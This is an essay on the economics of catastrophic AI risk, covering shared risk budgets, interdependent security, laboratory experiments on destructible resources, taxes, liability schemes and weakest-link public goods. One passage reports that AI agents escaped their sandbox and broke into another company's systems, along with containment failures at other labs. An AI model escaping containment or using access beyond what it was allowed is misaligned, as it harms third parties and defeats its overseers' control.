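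Risk also differs from carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere long after a country emits it. If a developer takes a 3 per cent risk and nothing goes wrong, there may be no lasting damage, and people will be tempted to start the count again. An annual ceiling on risk would allow this, much as a fishery renews its quota each season. But a 1 per cent risk each year adds up to 9.6 per cent over ten years, so a society that wants to limit its risk over a century has to keep counting the risks it has already survived.

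Pitsuwan models successive generations deciding whether to experiment with a risky technology. Each generation gets private benefits from experimenting, while the costs of a catastrophe are public. Each therefore wants to experiment while the others refrain, and together they experiment too much. An experiment that ends without a catastrophe also encourages later generations to try again. Some encouragement is reasonable, because the result is evidence that the technology is safer than people feared. But under a shared risk budget, each experiment would leave less room for the next.

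### How a rival's risk changes the value of care

When developers share a fixed risk budget, each must be more careful if its rivals are reckless, because less of the budget remains. Without a limit on total risk, self-interested developers have reason to be less careful when their rivals are reckless.

Suppose a developer can remove a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by delaying a release. If everyone else is safe, the delay raises the chance of survival from 90 to 100 per cent, a gain of 10 percentage points. If the others already create a 50 per cent risk, it raises the chance from 45 to 50 per cent, a gain of 5 points. The delay removes the developer's own risk in both cases, but the gain is smaller in the second because there is an even chance that somebody else will cause the catastrophe anyway.

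The economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther studied problems of this kind under the name interdependent security. Airline baggage is the standard example. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. The more unscreened bags arrive from elsewhere, the less the airline gains from its own screening. Write *p* for the risk that a party can remove, *q* for the risk it faces from others, *L* for its loss in a disaster and *c* for the cost of the precaution. When the risks are independent and the disaster can happen only once, a self-interested party pays for the precaution if

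*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

As *q* rises, the right-hand side shrinks and the party has less reason to pay.

A group of developers can therefore get stuck taking no precautions, even when all of them would be better off if everyone did. Suppose each of eleven developers could remove a 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe at a cost of 6, and each would lose 100 if a catastrophe happened. If the other ten take the precaution, the eleventh saves an expected 10 by taking it too, which is more than it costs. If none of the others does, the chance that they all avoid causing a catastrophe is only 35 per cent, so the eleventh developer's precaution saves an expected 3.5, which is less than it costs. Both outcomes are stable, although the total risk is 69 per cent when nobody takes the precaution. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to.

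In a fishery, heavy use by others usually makes further use less attractive. When many boats are already out, each additional boat catches less, so some owners stay in port, which slows the decline a little. With catastrophic risk, a developer has less to lose by adding risk when others have already added a lot, so one reckless developer can make the rest less cautious. This is an important difference from a common-pool resource, and it makes the problem worse than the comparison suggests.

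*The Opportunity Costs of Conservation with Deterministic and Probabilistic Degradation Externalities* (Blanco, Lopez and Walker, 2012) describes a laboratory experiment that tested a small version of this incentive. Four participants shared a fund of 100 tokens, and each could move up to 25 into a private account. Each token left in the fund paid each participant 0.5 units of experimental money. In one version, a token in a private account paid its owner 0.6 units, so moving a token gained the owner 0.1 units and cost the other three a combined 1.5 units.

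The researchers then added a risk that the remaining fund would lose half its value, and each token anyone took raised that risk by 1 percentage point. The first token now brought the person who took it an expected net loss of about 0.15, because almost the whole fund was at stake. But if the others had taken 75 tokens, taking one more brought a gain of about 0.23, because there was little left to lose. A self-interested participant should take nothing if fewer than 30 tokens had been taken, and as much as possible if more had been.

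Participants took less when the private reward was lower, and even less when their taking could damage the fund. How much they cut back depended on how much they expected others to take, as expected from the incentives. But the group as a whole didn't cut back enough to offset the expected losses from the added danger. Blanco and colleagues deliberately gave participants no information between decisions about one another's choices, which makes the setting closer to that of developers who can't observe their rivals' precautions. The stakes were small sums of money, so the experiment is better evidence about how expectations affect restraint than about how much restraint people would show if their lives depended on it.

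### Experiments on resources that people can destroy

Other laboratory work comes closer to a risk budget, because participants could see a limit below which they were safe. In Walker and Gardner's *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources* (1992), people drew repeatedly from a shared resource, which was more likely to be destroyed the more the whole group took. Once it was destroyed, nobody could earn anything more from it.

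They first used game theory to predict what self-interested players would do. The relevant prediction is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player would gain by departing alone at any stage of the game. Where the predicted play carried more than a negligible chance of destruction, the participants destroyed the resource every time, usually quickly, and gave up a large part of what they could have earned.

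Some groups had a range of total use that carried no risk. Staying inside it was also an equilibrium, so no participant had a reason to be the first to leave, and earnings there were close to the best possible. Some of these groups moved towards the safe outcome for a while, but they generally couldn't keep to it, and they destroyed the resource too.

This suggests that announcing a ceiling on AI risk may not be enough. The participants knew the limit and had an interest in respecting it if the others did. But they still had to trust one another and work out how much each would take, without being able to discuss either.

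Muller and Vickers (1996), in *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probabilistic Destruction*, repeated the experiment and found the same rapid destruction when participants couldn't talk. They then let five groups talk face to face. Three stayed in the safe zone, and the other two quickly destroyed their resource. Success depended heavily on whether a leader emerged in the discussion. Five groups are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result is weaker than one might expect from Ostrom's experiments. In those, people depleted the resource gradually, and talking brought groups close to the best harvest. A group may not get the chance to correct a bad start when the resource can vanish all at once.

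AI developers are also in a harder position than these participants because nobody knows where a safe zone would end, or whether there is one. *Dilemmas, coordination and defection*, a modelling paper published through the US Forest Service, examines common-pool resources with a tipping point, a stock level below which the damage is permanent. Users who are unsure where the tipping point lies face both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem. The model has two equilibria, and both end in overuse, though one is worse. Not knowing the limit can therefore itself encourage overuse, so there is less reason to hope that uncertainty would lead developers to leave a generous margin.

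Fishers can learn from smaller catches that they have taken too much. In a public lecture described in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that the lack of such lessons makes rare catastrophes a separate kind of problem. In his "tragedy of the uncommons", people misjudge and mismanage dangers they have hardly ever seen. A risk budget would face both this problem and overuse, because developers would be tempted to exceed it and would get few signals that they had.

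### Whether "The Tragedy of the AI Commons" has a commons in it

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021), the best-known formal treatment of AI as a commons problem, examines when AI researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines, rather than how developers draw on a limited amount of tolerable risk. An earlier survey had found 84 documents setting out AI principles, nearly all of them recent. None was enforceable, and following them takes time and money.

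Their model divides a population into groups. Each member starts with the same endowment and decides whether to cooperate, which costs a fraction *c* of it. If enough members of a group cooperate, everyone in the group keeps what they have left. Otherwise, with probability *r*, everyone loses a fraction *m* of the endowment. For example, a group of ten might need five cooperators, with an endowment of 1, a cost of 0.1 and an expected loss of 0.5 if cooperation fails.

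| Number of others who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Exactly four | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Five or more | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A self-interested member cooperates only in the middle row, where one more cooperator decides the outcome. LaCroix and Mohseni then let members compare their payoffs with those of randomly chosen others and tend to copy whoever is doing better. In their simulations, cooperation does best when it requires little sacrifice, when members think failure would be likely and very harmful, and when groups are small. Cooperating guarantees success in a group of one, but one member's choice makes almost no difference in a very large group, so those who don't cooperate get higher payoffs and others copy them.

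In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, group members together create protection from a loss, which is a public good within the group. The model has no stock that people draw down. Endowments are fixed, defectors don't take anything from a common pool, and no damage carries over from one round to the next. LaCroix and Mohseni call the situation a social dilemma, which is accurate and doesn't require a common-pool resource.

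The threshold does produce something like a budget, though. In the group of ten, five members can defect without harming anyone, so there are five free places. Each member who takes one leaves fewer for the rest, and a sixth defector exposes the whole group to the loss. The places are subtractable for the same reason that a risk budget is, because the total must stay within a limit. They also renew every round, so they are more like an annual quota than a remaining carbon budget.

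The advice to work in small groups applies poorly to catastrophic risk. In the model, a group that fails loses only its own endowments, and other groups can copy a successful one. If one group of developers caused a global catastrophe, the groups that had cooperated would suffer as well. Small groups might still help a safety practice spread, but they couldn't protect their members from a catastrophe caused by outsiders. LaCroix and Mohseni present their results as tentative hypotheses to combine with evidence, and they wrote about ethics guidelines in general, including agreements on fairness and privacy.

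### Rules that judge one developer at a time

No law in force appears to cap the total risk that all AI developers create. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks of their own models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and explain how they apply them. Companies' own safety frameworks also set conditions for training or releasing their own systems. A company could meet all these requirements without knowing how much risk its competitors were taking.

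Limits on each developer reduce the total risk but don't cap it. Even if every car passes an exhaust test, a city's air can get worse as more people buy cars. Similarly, a rule that allowed each developer a 1 per cent risk would permit a total of 4.9 per cent with five developers and 9.6 per cent with ten. Nobody has set a limit on the total, so the risk budget that developers would draw on is still a proposal.

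Some companies do take rivals into account in their rules, but in a way that can loosen the limit. They judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available systems already create. A test in Meta's 2025 framework was whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the listed catastrophes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

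There is a good argument for this approach when one model can substitute for another. If anyone can already download a model that gives detailed help with making a biological weapon, a second company protects very few people by withholding an equally helpful one. The risks from the two models overlap almost completely, so adding them as if they were independent would count the same attack twice.

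The argument is weaker for accidents. The chance that a rival will lose control of its system doesn't make a developer's own system any safer. And where the risks are independent, a marginal test becomes easier to pass when other developers are more reckless. Suppose a rule forbids any release that raises the total risk by more than 6 percentage points. A system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails the test when everyone else is safe, because it adds 10 points. When others already create a 50 per cent risk, the same system adds only 5 points and passes. A risk budget would instead become stricter in the second case.

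Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose regulators permit any release that adds less than 1 percentage point of risk, and companies release twenty models, each with an independent risk of 0.5 per cent. Every release passes because each company counts only the risk its model adds to that of earlier releases, but the total risk reaches about 9.5 per cent. Two rivals can cause a similar increase if each relaxes its safeguards and cites the other's last release as the new baseline.

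One remedy is to fix the baseline, for example by comparing every new model with the systems available on a particular date. The twentieth company would then have to count the risk from the previous nineteen releases as well as its own, and a limit on the increase in risk since that date would amount to a risk budget. But the early companies would use up the budget, and a latecomer might have to hold back a model safer than any of theirs, unless regulators reserved part of the budget for newcomers or made the early companies reduce their own risk.

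## The case that AI risk is a harm imposed on others

A shared bad, which economists call a public bad, is a harm that nobody affected can escape and that is no smaller for one person because others suffer it too. Smog is the usual example. People who put catastrophic AI risk in this category argue that companies build and sell AI systems for their own reasons and endanger everyone else as a by-product. Unlike the risk-budget view, this one doesn't depend on an agreed ceiling, because a risky developer endangers everyone whether or not governments have set a limit.

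AI development has already harmed outsiders on a small scale. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures that summer. The Hugging Face break-in was an externality but not a shared bad, because the victim was a single company that could ask for compensation. A global catastrophe would have billions of victims, and perhaps nobody would be left to compensate them.

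### Less harm or more safety

Mathematically, reducing a shared bad is the same as increasing a public good. If *R* is the total risk of catastrophe and safety is *S* = 1 − *R*, any measure that lowers *R* by one percentage point raises *S* by one point. People value the change equally whether it is called less risk or more safety. The measure is worthwhile when it costs less than the sum of what everyone would pay for it, the same test as in the five-state example.

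Suppose a developer would earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a system now instead of testing it for another year. Releasing it now would create a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in harm to others, an expected harm of $10 billion. The public could pay the developer to wait, or a government could charge the developer for the risk.

| | The public pays $4 billion for a delay | The government charges $10 billion for an early release |
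|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | Wait | Wait |
| Developer's gain or loss, compared with a free early release | +$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| Everyone else's gain | +$6 billion | +$10 billion |
| Total gain | +$7 billion | +$7 billion |

The developer waits in both cases and the total gain is the same, but a different party ends up with $4 billion. Paying for a delay implies that the developer is free to endanger others unless they buy it off, while the charge implies that others are entitled to safety.

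Paying developers for restraint and charging them for risk are equivalent only while the number of developers stays fixed. Payments may attract new companies that threaten a risky release in order to collect, whereas a charge makes risky projects less attractive. Payments also invite free riding, since the public has to raise the money. A charge avoids this problem but requires an authority that can enforce it. If the developer is in another country, paying may be the only option.

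The comparison with smog also has a limit, because an AI catastrophe would harm the developers too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build general AI, contrasts the usual externality, where third parties bear all the harm, with a catastrophe that harms all the competitors alike. In that case, the externality is only the harm to others. With eight billion victims, that is still nearly all of the harm, though a developer's own share may affect how careful it is.

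### Capability and defence

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, described the problem in his Giblin Lecture of May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). In his model, the probability of extinction, *P*, rises with the stock of dangerous capability, *A*, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, *D*. Dangerous capability includes more powerful and autonomous models, stronger hacking skills and faster AI-assisted research. Defensive capacity includes research on controlling AI systems, methods for testing and monitoring them, and institutions willing to slow their release.

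Efforts to reduce the risk, *M*, can work through either stock:

d*P*/d*M* = (∂*P*/∂*A*)(∂*A*/∂*M*) + (∂*P*/∂*D*)(∂*D*/∂*M*).

The first term is the effect of holding back dangerous capability, and the second is the effect of strengthening defence. Both are negative, so either kind of effort makes extinction less likely.

Developers have much better reasons to build capability (*A*) than defence (*D*). Capability brings them profits or a strategic advantage, while many of the benefits of defence go to rivals and future generations. Leigh calls this an innovation externality. His formula gives only the direction of each effect, so the following figures are invented. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent multiplied by *A*/*D*, and both stocks start at 1. A catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, and one company's owners would bear 1 per cent of that. The company has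 $1 billion to spend, which would raise either stock by a tenth.

| Use of $1 billion | Extra revenue | Change in the world's expected loss | Net result for the company | Net result for everyone, company included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise capability by 10% | $3 billion | +$10 billion | +$1.9 billion | −$8 billion |
| Raise defence by 10% | None | −$9.1 billion | −$0.9 billion | +$8.1 billion |

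The company builds capability, although defence would be far better for the world. The table leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If a more capable system gave them another $12 billion in benefits, building it would be worthwhile despite the danger. Leigh objects to the mix of innovation that markets produce, not to innovation as such.

He also calls the survival of humanity a global public good, and the two descriptions are compatible. The public-good argument explains why there is too little defence, and the externality explains why there is also too much dangerous capability. Public money for safety research addresses only the shortage of defence. In the example, if capability doubled while defence grew by half, the yearly risk would still rise from 1 to 1.33 per cent.

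In practice, the two stocks are hard to separate. Leigh accepts that better modelling in biology can help design both vaccines and pathogens, and the same is true of some AI research. A policy that discourages *A* may therefore discourage some of *D*.

### Charging for danger in advance

The traditional remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others. For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, the tax would equal the expected harm. Because the government collects it in advance, the tax works even if a catastrophe would leave nobody to sue or be sued.

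The tax rate is hard to work out. Leigh points out that the yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, which insurers know from long experience, but nobody has such experience with extinction. The right tax on a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is $10 billion, but it rises to $100 billion if the chance is 1 in 100. For a 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, it would be $1 trillion. A company that couldn't pay would have to stop, so a full tax on a large enough risk amounts to a ban.

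Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss taxes on company profits, on AI services and on specific AI activities. Besides measurement, they list problems of incidence (who ends up paying), leakage (companies moving the activity to a place that doesn't tax it) and reduced innovation. A tax on computing power would be easier to set, but it would charge a careful training run as much as a careless one. Faivre and Cen note that taxes can compensate for unevenly shared costs and pay for regulators, which may justify a tax even if its rate poorly matches the danger.

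In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) mentions a related scheme in which a government acts as insurer of last resort for existential catastrophes, which private insurers can't cover, and charges developers a premium based on their risk. Since nobody could collect after extinction, the premium would effectively be a Pigouvian tax, which the government could spend on safety. This still requires an estimate of each developer's risk, but the government could revise the premium as evidence came in.

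### Suing afterwards, or forbidding the activity

Liability makes whoever causes a harm compensate the victims. A company that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to prevent it, and a court can set the amount after the damage is known. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill that would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Its main argument against a negligence standard is that victims couldn't prove negligence because the relevant decisions happen out of their sight, inside a few laboratories.

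But a company can't pay out more than it has. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives an example of how this weakens strict liability. A developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion. If its assets are worth $800 billion, it would lose all of them in either disaster. Its expected loss is therefore $8 billion in both cases, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, even though the more profitable one raises the expected damage from $10 billion to $50 billion.

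A negligence rule can work better here, because a developer that takes the extra precautions may persuade a court that it acted reasonably and keep its assets. However, the victims of a careful developer then get no compensation, and courts must decide what reasonable care means for a very new technology. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, even though society relies heavily on them to do so. He concludes that governments or independent experts must supervise developers before any harm occurs.

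The larger the disaster, the more often insolvency would matter. Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups might not. But Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion in damage, and one estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, which is more than any AI company could pay.

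Extinction would also leave no courts to award damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in an interview for AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls such harms "practically non-compensable". His solution, also discussed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, is punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost) in smaller cases. Suppose releasing a system creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, for which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $1 billion. If the same release has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident of a related kind, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer's expected payment before release would then be $1 billion, equal to the expected harm. This works only if dangerous systems tend to cause smaller accidents first and courts can estimate the larger risk.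 Many start-ups also couldn't pay $10 billion.

Prohibition avoids the need to price the risk or collect damages. In a model of liability for AI products by Chen and co-authors, a well-designed liability rule can lead companies to reduce ordinary risks efficiently, but not when companies must direct research specifically at extreme risks. Regulation that limits extreme risks can then work better. However, a ban also gives up the benefits of what it forbids, and Ramakrishnan shows how hard it is to decide which hacking skills to forbid. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software also helps the people who repair it. A fine for breaking the ban would meet the same obstacles as damages, so regulators have to enforce the ban before harm occurs, through inspections or control of the computers that developers need.

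### Making rivals share the bill

In 2025 Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a way to hold the industry liable for more than any one company can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, modelled the scheme on the guaranty funds of American states, through which insurance companies cover the claims of a competitor that fails. It would work as follows:

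1. A frontier developer causes a catastrophe, and a court finds it liable under the existing law.
2. The developer pays until it has nothing left, or until it reaches some other threshold that the law sets.
3. The other frontier developers pay the rest.
4. Each pays in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula estimates from such things as computing power, model size and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses formulas of this kind to decide what each bank owes.

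Suppose there are four developers, W, X, Y and Z. Each year Z has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion in damage, but it can pay only $50 billion. W, X and Y, whose riskiness scores are 5, 3 and 2, would have to pay the remaining $150 billion.

| Developer | Payment if Z causes the catastrophe | Expected yearly cost | Yearly saving if Z halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (score 5) | $75 billion | $750 million | $375 million |
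| X (score 3) | $45 billion | $450 million | $225 million |
| Y (score 2) | $30 billion | $300 million | $150 million |
| Z | $50 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| Total | $200 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

Suppose Z could halve its risk with tests that cost $700 million a year. The tests would prevent $1 billion a year in expected damage, but Z would save only $250 million, so it has no financial reason to run them. Under ordinary liability, the remaining benefit would go to potential victims. Under Friedman's scheme, that benefit goes to W, X and Y, which together save $750 million. If they contributed $500 million in proportion to their scores, all four companies would save more than they spent.

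They could also put pressure on Z. Friedman suggests that developers might insure one another through a jointly owned fund and reserve fuller cover for companies that meet the fund's safety standards. They might also agree to outside audits or share tools for controlling AI systems, since a tool that makes a rival safer would reduce everyone's expected costs. A shorter version of the proposal is titled *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*.

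Free riding would still be possible on a smaller scale, because Z would need at least $450 million from its rivals, which is more than any one of W, X or Y would save. But three companies that know each other can reach an agreement much more easily than billions of potential victims can.

Spreading a loss can also create moral hazard, where people take less care because others will bear part of the cost. Z might take more risks if it expected its rivals to rescue it early. Friedman's simplest answer is to collect nothing from the others until Z has exhausted its own assets. That might destroy a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy what was left, so he also considers lower thresholds and loans that Z would have to repay. He adds that moral hazard already exists, because victims bear whatever an insolvent company can't pay. His scheme would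 shift this cost to companies that are better able to do something about it.

It is less clear whether rivals can supervise each other. According to LawAI, insurers prevent moral hazard by requiring safety standards, auditing their customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to pay when a customer breaks the terms. A rival would have no automatic right to inspect Z's laboratory, and Z would have commercial reasons to keep it out. W couldn't refuse to pay Z's victims either. Safety agreements between competitors may also conflict with antitrust law, so Friedman suggests writing an exemption into the statute.

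The riskiness formula is also weak because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its caution. If W doubled its spending on safety without changing its size, its score might not fall. To reward precautions, the formula needs to include audit results or accident records, which are harder to compare.

Trout's work on insurance raises a more basic doubt. He had expected insolvency to be the main reason developers take too little care, but concluded that other pressures mattered at least as much, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, a larger potential bill may do little to slow the race. Friedman's scheme also depends on courts holding someone liable, and it only raises the limit on what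 victims can recover. There would be no payments after extinction, and the whole industry might be unable to pay for a disaster that cost $16 trillion, especially if the disaster also made investors abandon AI companies.

### When many people contribute to the harm

A catastrophe could have many causes. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a virus, one company might have trained the model, another built the application, a third supplied the computers, and a government subsidised the data centre. The terrorist is the most obvious culprit. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers certified by government-approved private bodies be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ramakrishnan notes that American courts have likewise generally declined to hold sellers of dangerous products strictly liable for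 what buyers do with them.

One reply is that victims can receive compensation before anyone settles how much each party contributed to the harm. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developers of a model jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the whole sum from any of them. That company could then recover part of it from the others according to their causal contributions. A companion bill on product liability would extend joint liability to distributors and to companies that deploy the model. If a court found damages of $10 billion and judged the developer 60 per cent responsible, the developer might have to pay everything first and then reclaim $4 billion from the other companies. If they were bankrupt, the developer would bear that loss.

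Nuclear law goes further and makes the operator of a power plant liable even when a supplier caused the accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends similar treatment for developers of frontier models, on the grounds that they can prevent a catastrophe at the lowest cost. Responsibility then depends on who is best placed to act, and a court doesn't need to divide the blame. But the other companies in the supply chain then have less reason to be careful. Trout would also cap the developer's liability to keep it insurable, which would leave the victims or the state to bear any damage above the cap.

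Both arrangements still require proof that a particular AI system caused the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that secrecy at many laboratories makes this difficult, and recommend that developers keep detailed records, as the nuclear industry does. A tax or a safety rule doesn't require this proof, because it applies to what each company does before any disaster happens.

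These replies work for companies, because a government can tax them and a court can order them to pay, but they work much less well for states. A government may subsidise risky projects, urge its companies to go faster or build dangerous systems itself, and foreign courts can rarely make it pay for the consequences. Other governments can demand that it stop, but if it refuses they will have to offer it something or threaten it, and each will be tempted to leave doing so to the others.

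## Whether the weakest, the best or the total effort decides safety

A government that leaves others to stop a dangerous AI project is relying on their efforts to be enough. Whether they are enough depends on the kind of public good. One country can protect every other by deflecting an asteroid, but if one country lets a disease persist after the rest have stamped it out, everyone remains exposed. These goods differ in their aggregation rule, the rule by which separate contributions combine into the total supply. This rule largely determines who has a reason to contribute and who can get away with free riding.

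### Three rules and an island of dikes

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for the supply of a public good, under which it equals the sum of all contributions, the smallest contribution or the largest. He illustrated the second rule with a low-lying island called Anarchia. In Brooks's retelling, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each inhabitant builds a dike along his own coast, and the whole island floods once the sea gets over the lowest dike. If three islanders build dikes 3, 5 and 9 metres high, the island is safe only from water up to 3 metres, and the extra height of the other two dikes adds no protection.

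City walls provide examples of the other two rules in Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If everyone works on one wall and its strength depends on all their work, contributions of 3, 5 and 9 give a total of 17. If they build separate walls and only the highest matters, the supply is 9. Writing *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the contributions and *X* for the amount everyone enjoys, the rules are:

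- sum: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- minimum, or weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)
- maximum, or best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

People may contribute different amounts under different rules. Suppose a metre of dike or wall costs its builder 1. When protection is *h* metres high, extra height is worth 3/*h* per metre to islander A, 5/*h* to B and 9/*h* to C. An islander building all the protection alone would stop when extra height was worth no more than it cost, at 3 metres for A, 5 for B and 9 for C. The table shows what happens when they share the island.

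| Rule | Supply if they build 3, 5 and 9 | Who builds out of self-interest | Resulting supply | Best supply for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17 | C alone | 9 | 17 |
| Minimum | 3 | All three, to the same height | 3 at most | About 5.7 |
| Maximum | 9 | C alone, or B alone | 9 or 5 | 17 |

Extra height is worth 17/*h* per metre to the three islanders together. Under the sum and maximum rules, one person can add a metre of protection at a cost of 1, so the group does best at 17 metres. Under the minimum rule, all three dikes have to rise together at a cost of 3 per metre, so the group does best at about 5.7 metres.

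Under the sum rule, A and B free ride because once C has built 9 metres, another metre is worth 5/9 to B and 1/3 to A, less than it would cost either of them.

The maximum rule gives people an even stronger reason to wait for somebody else. If B has already built a 5-metre wall, C can't add 4 metres to it. C would have to pay 9 for a whole new wall, and the extra protection is worth only about 5.3 to C. So C relies on B's wall, even though C would have built a higher one if B had done nothing.

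Under the minimum rule, no islander gains by free riding. If everyone has built 3 metres and A lowers his dike to 2, he saves 1 but loses protection worth about 1.2 to him. B and C would lose even more by cutting back. Nobody gains by building higher alone either, so each islander wants to match the lowest of the others' dikes, up to the height he wants for himself.

But matching can also keep all the dikes low. If the islanders all expect dikes of 1 metre, each will build 1 metre. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that any common level is an equilibrium, from zero up to the lowest level that any member wants. On the island, that means any height from 0 to 3 metres, though all three islanders would prefer 3 to anything lower.

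Even 3 metres is too low for the group, because A's preference limits the others. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his original paper, compares the range between two parties' preferred heights to a bargaining problem, where one can gain only at the other's expense. Payments can solve this problem. Raising all the dikes from 3 to 5.7 metres would make A worse off by about 0.8, B better off by 0.5 and C better off by 3.1, so C could pay A to build higher and still be better off.

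### What people do in experiments

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that people free ride least under the minimum rule and most under the maximum rule. When participants contributed in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules, but when they submitted sealed bids at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the ideal outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer suggest that people free ride much less than traditional theory predicts partly because many real goods don't follow the sum rule.

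Taking turns helps under the minimum rule because no one has to guess what the others will do. Varian shows that whoever goes first can choose the highest level of effort that everyone is willing to match, knowing that the others will follow. When people choose without seeing each other's choices, one person's pessimistic guess about the rest can leave everyone less safe.

Under the sum rule, taking turns can reduce total protection. Suppose only B and C live on the island and C decides first. C can build nothing and leave B to build 5 metres, which suits C better than building 9 metres himself, so total protection falls from 9 metres to 5. An AI company that publicly commits to safety measures before its rivals may therefore encourage them to match it or to relax, depending on which rule applies.

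Later work gives less reason for optimism about the minimum rule. Hirshleifer thought people would naturally settle on the best of the possible matching levels, but Cornes and Hartley report that experiments have not supported this. Barbieri and Malueg add in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when participants know their own costs but not each other's, even the best equilibrium is inefficient. AI developers are in a similar position, because they rarely know how much a safety measure would cost a competitor.

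The evidence on the maximum rule is also mixed. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* identifies best-shot as one of three laboratory games in which the simple theory of selfish players fails. It is therefore safer to rely on the ranking of the three rules than on exact predictions of how much people will contribute.

### Building an inner wall

Brooks argues that the island of dikes is a poor example of the minimum rule. He imagines a square island, with A owning the western half and B the eastern half. In the usual story, A's dike is useless if B builds nothing, because the sea comes in from the east. But A could also build a dike across the middle of the island and protect his own half, whatever B does.

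This would take three side-lengths of dike instead of two. B could then use A's inner wall and protect the eastern half with only two more, for a total of five. If they cooperated, they could surround the whole island with four. Cooperation still saves them the cost of the inner wall, but A no longer needs B's cooperation to survive. If B cares little about flooding, the two can be better off overall when A builds alone.

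Whether AI safety follows the minimum rule therefore depends partly on whether a country can build the equivalent of an inner wall. A well-protected power grid serves as one against AI-assisted cyberattacks, but no country can wall itself off from an AI system that threatens all of humanity. The minimum rule describes protection against extinction better than it describes protection against smaller disasters.

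Many goods fall between the extremes. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) call a good "weaker-link" if the smallest contribution has the greatest effect but larger ones still help. Their examples include eradicating pests and protecting a computer network from viruses. In a "better-shot" good, the largest contribution matters most, but smaller ones also help. For example, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed different polio vaccines, and the world benefited from having both.

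Free riding can return as soon as the minimum rule loosens. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each contribute zero, one or two units to a weaker-link good, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute two units, each receives 8 and pays 4, for a net gain of 4. If one country cuts its contribution to one unit, it receives 6.5 and pays 2, for a net gain of 4.5, so both countries want to cut back. If neither country randomizes its choice, the only stable outcomes are those in which one contributes a single unit and gains 1, while the other contributes nothing and gains 3.

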